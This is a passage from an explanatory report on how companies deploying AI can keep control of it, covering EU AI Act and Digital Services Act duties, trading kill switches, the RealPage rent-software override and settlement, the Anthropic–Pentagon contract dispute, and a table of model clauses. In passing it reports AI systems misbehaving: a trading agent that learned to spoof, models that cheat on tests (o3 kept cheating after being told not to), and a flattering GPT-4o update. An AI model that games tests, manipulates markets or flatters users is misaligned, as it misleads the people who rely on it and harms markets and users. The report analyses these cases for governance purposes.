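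These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. For the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they now start on December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into products, the trade association Leaseurope gives the date as August 2, 2028. Until then, a deployer has these rights only if its contract grants them, which gives buyers a good reason to use the model clauses now.

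Annex III includes AI intended for recruitment, including for placing targeted job ads. The Act could therefore cover the delivery of job ads, though a platform might argue that it built its system to deliver ads of every kind. The list does not include social media feeds or trading algorithms. A general language model isn't high-risk by itself, but a hiring tool built on one may be.

Article 14 concerns individual outputs. It lets a recruiter reject the system's ranking of one applicant, or of every applicant, but doesn't give the recruiter a way to change how the system ranks the next group. To notice a pattern across many decisions, the deployer needs data about the people affected. The amendments may help, since Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

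### Choice of feed under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act covers the feeds that the AI Act leaves out. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. If a platform offers several options, it must let users switch between them easily. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling.

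These rights let users choose between feeds but give them no say in what either feed promotes. A newspaper that depends on the ranking gets only an explanation. Regulators can do more, because the largest platforms must assess the risks their systems pose to society and reduce them, if necessary by changing the algorithm.

The European Commission has been slow to use that power on ranking. In January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, over misleading verification badges, X's ad archive and researchers' access to data. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of X to cover the switch to a recommender based on Grok, the company's language model. The following month it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its personalized recommender, broke the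 law.

By then the Amsterdam court had ordered Meta to make users' choice of feed permanent, in a case brought by a Dutch digital rights group. Private claims may therefore be the faster route when the complaint concerns one setting. A claim that a ranking formula rewards outrage would need internal evidence that usually only a regulator can demand.

### Limits and stop switches in trading

Financial regulators require controls that other deployers have to negotiate. Under the US market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange must automatically block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an implausible price or size, or appears to be a duplicate.

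If a firm has set a $2 million limit and its positions and open orders already total $1.9 million, the system must reject a further $150,000 order before it reaches the market. Knight had a $2 million limit too, but no system that blocked orders exceeding it. The rule generally requires the broker to keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The rule doesn't expressly require a switch that stops everything.

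The EU's equivalent, called RTS 6, does. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once, on every exchange it uses. Other parts of RTS 6 act earlier:

- The firm tests each algorithm in an environment separate from the live market, then introduces it with limits on the size and number of its orders.
- Controls before each trade cap the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages sent.
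- A counter disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns it back on.
- Monitoring of live trading must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.
- Automated surveillance looks for signs of market manipulation.

RTS 6 also covers software that a firm buys. The firm remains fully responsible for it and must have enough knowledge and documentation to comply. This strengthens the firm's position in negotiations with suppliers, because it could not lawfully use the software if the supplier withheld the documents.

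None of these controls changes what an algorithm has learned. If a firm had stopped Byrd's unrestricted agent and later restarted it, the agent would have had the same table of estimated rewards and the same incentive to spoof. A stop also leaves the firm holding any shares the agent has bought. Cancelling every open order was the last step in Byrd's hand-written spoofing program, so an emergency stop could complete the manipulation it was meant to prevent.

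Limits on single orders can miss spoofing because the harm comes from the sequence of orders. Surveillance is the only item on the list that could detect that sequence, and it works only as well as its detector. The stop switch is still essential because it limits the loss while the firm retrains or replaces the agent.

### The right to reject a recommended rent

An override can be formally available but hard to use. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued it for allegedly helping competing landlords align their prices. The amended complaint, published in the Federal Register (2025), describes how two RealPage products, AIRM and YieldStar, handled disagreement with their recommended rents.

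Each morning, a property manager could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. The manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to reject them one by one, with a written business reason for each. A RealPage adviser reviewed the reasons and could raise a disagreement with the manager's supervisor. One client told RealPage that the design was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" accept.

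The software could also accept its own recommendations. By default, this feature approved changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. Four weeks at the weekly limit would raise a rent by 36% without anyone approving a price. Landlords could lower the limits or turn the feature off. According to the complaint, RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant clients to turn it on with limits of 0%, so that the advisers would later only have to persuade them to raise the limits.

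Landlords that used the advisory service also agreed to quote rents only from the software, to change how they paid commission to leasing agents, and to judge the product by revenue growth instead of occupancy. Those terms took away some of the control that a landlord would otherwise have had.

These are allegations, and RealPage settled without admitting them. They also aren't a clear example of a discovered strategy, because people at RealPage wrote the rules that allegedly pushed rents up. The case is useful here mainly because it shows what the government thought a working override required.

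The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars RealPage from including any feature that "prohibits, disincentivizes, or impedes in any way" a user's ability to reject a price. RealPage may not reward customers for accepting recommendations or reward its own staff for getting customers to accept them. Each customer must set its own limits for automatic acceptance. RealPage must also retrain its models without recent data from competing landlords, which no landlord could have done itself.

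Another term corrects a one-sided rule. The complaint alleged that the software never recommended a rent below a minimum based on competitors' rents but could exceed the corresponding maximum. Suppose the minimum is $1,800 and the maximum is $2,200. If a landlord allows recommendations up to 5% above the maximum, or $2,310, the software must now be able to go 5% below the minimum, to $1,710.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the government may inspect the software's code. The reviewer in the Meta settlement mostly rechecked figures that Meta supplied. The RealPage judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage had denied wrongdoing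 and, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025), presented the deal as an endorsement of changes it had already made or planned.

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, doubts that a right to reject prices will do enough. It imagines RealPage recommending a 20% increase to every landlord in a market, which would raise the rent on a $2,000 apartment to $2,400. Each landlord could instead charge $2,200, a 10% increase, fairly confident that its competitors had received similar advice. Because RealPage counts a price as accepted only if it is within 1% of the recommendation, it would record every landlord as having rejected the advice, even though rents rose 10%.

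The complaint offers some support for this. By RealPage's definition, landlords accepted only 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases between 2017 and mid-2023, but more than 85% of final prices were within 5% of the recommendation. These figures don't show whether the advice influenced landlords who rejected it or the software was good at predicting what they would have charged anyway.

The institute also points out that a landlord may still enter what it has learned about its competitors into the software, which can use it to recommend prices. The institute says the judgment also allows the software to be trained on this information, but the text forbids that. Its other main worry is that a loose definition might let RealPage keep using all its customers' private data to set each customer's rents. The Justice Department's explanation rules out that reading, but RealPage would have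 an incentive to argue for it.

Motive limits the override more than wording does. A property manager who wants to fill empty apartments may use it to lower a rent, but a landlord that profits from high rents has little reason to. Renters bear the harm and have no control over the software, though they did obtain compensation in a separate case against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a court approved those settlements in October 2026. A landlord that leaves pricing to a supplier can therefore still be sued over the results, and that risk may give it a better reason to check them than the override does.

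### A supplier that limits its customer

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the deployer wanted fewer restrictions than the developer would accept, which is the reverse of the usual problem. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

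Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the court's account of the dispute. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on February 26. On March 3 he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. On March 6 the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

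The designation also restricts other defense contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion about the risk.

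A customer can reasonably want fewer restrictions. An army can't safely depend on a system that its supplier might alter or restrict during an operation, and a business can't rely on instructions it tested on a model that has since changed. Running a pinned version of the model on the customer's own computers would address part of this concern, but it would not remove limits the developer had already trained into the model.

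There is also a good argument on Anthropic's side. If every deployer could remove a developer's restrictions, so could one that intended harm. The phrase "any lawful use" leaves the law as the only limit, and the law may not yet address what a new system makes possible. Anthropic had put its limits in a contract, and the Pentagon was free to decline it and buy from another company without labelling Anthropic a risk.

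On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it probably would, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

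The dispute also shows the limits of bargaining power. The Pentagon, one of the largest customers in the world, could not get the term it wanted by negotiating, and it could punish the refusal only because it is part of a government.

### Clauses a deployer could ask for

Each draft clause below addresses a failure described in this or an earlier section. They would need adapting to the product and to local law.

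| Clause | Failure it responds to | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer may test the system on its own tasks before launch and after each update | The ranking of models by how often they cheat changed from one test to another | Tests take time and staff |
| A tested version stays available for a fixed period, and the deployer can return to it within a day | Businesses on the newest GPT-4o could not undo the flattering update | Old versions use hardware and may have security flaws |
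| A feature that the deployer turns off stays off, including on copies, and nobody publishes altered content without its approval | Snag and Formada Social opted out of Meta's AI features and still got altered ads | Approval uses up the time the tool saves |
| The supplier discloses what the system maximizes and offers balanced delivery as an option | The STEM careers ad reached fewer women, and Facebook rejected the separate campaigns that could have corrected this | Balanced delivery may cost more per view |
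| The deployer receives results by affected group, with reach and cost | Meta's reviewer had no cost data and could not see that reach had fallen | Privacy law may restrict the data |
| The deployer sees proposed actions and the scores of the alternatives before they take effect | Reranking a bought trading agent requires scores that the supplier may withhold | The scores may reveal trade secrets, and checking them causes delay |
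| The deployer can stop the system and cancel its open actions without the supplier's help | Knight Capital had no procedure for halting its router | A sudden stop can cause losses of its own |
| Rejecting a recommendation takes no more effort than accepting it | RealPage allegedly required a written reason for each rejection | A deployer that profits from the advice won't reject it |
| If a harmful strategy persists past a deadline, the supplier retrains the system or pays for the deployer's move to another | Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect | The parties may disagree about what is harmful |

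The suppliers' objections about cost are partly fair. Keeping old models running takes computing power that could serve other customers, and a supplier with thousands of small clients can't give each one an audit. The clauses on persistent opt-outs and easy rejection should cost much less, because they mainly require the supplier to respect a setting or add a button. A deployer that can make only a few demands could start with those, then ask for a pinned version if the product allows it.

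Bargaining power is the harder problem. The Variance Reduction System and RealPage's new override terms both followed government lawsuits, and no customer negotiated either one. Small deployers could improve their position by asking for the same standard clauses, as public buyers in the EU can, so that a supplier would face one common request. A legal duty on the deployer can have a similar effect, as RTS 6 does for trading firms, but it can also leave a small firm responsible for a system that its supplier refuses to explain.

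Even a signed clause may be difficult to enforce. A court can't easily decide whether a system has kept a "harmful strategy" unless the contract defines the harm with a number, such as a maximum gap between groups. However, the supplier can then meet that number as cheaply as possible, and Meta's targets allowed it to leave out a fixed share of ads of any size. The supplier also holds most of the evidence, so a right to the logs matters as much as the clause itself. If the contract still caps liability, the damages may not cover the deployer's legal fees.

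A right to end the contract without proving fault avoids most of these difficulties, since the deployer can use it on its own judgment. Its value depends on whether the deployer has an alternative provider, and an advertiser on Google Search has almost none.
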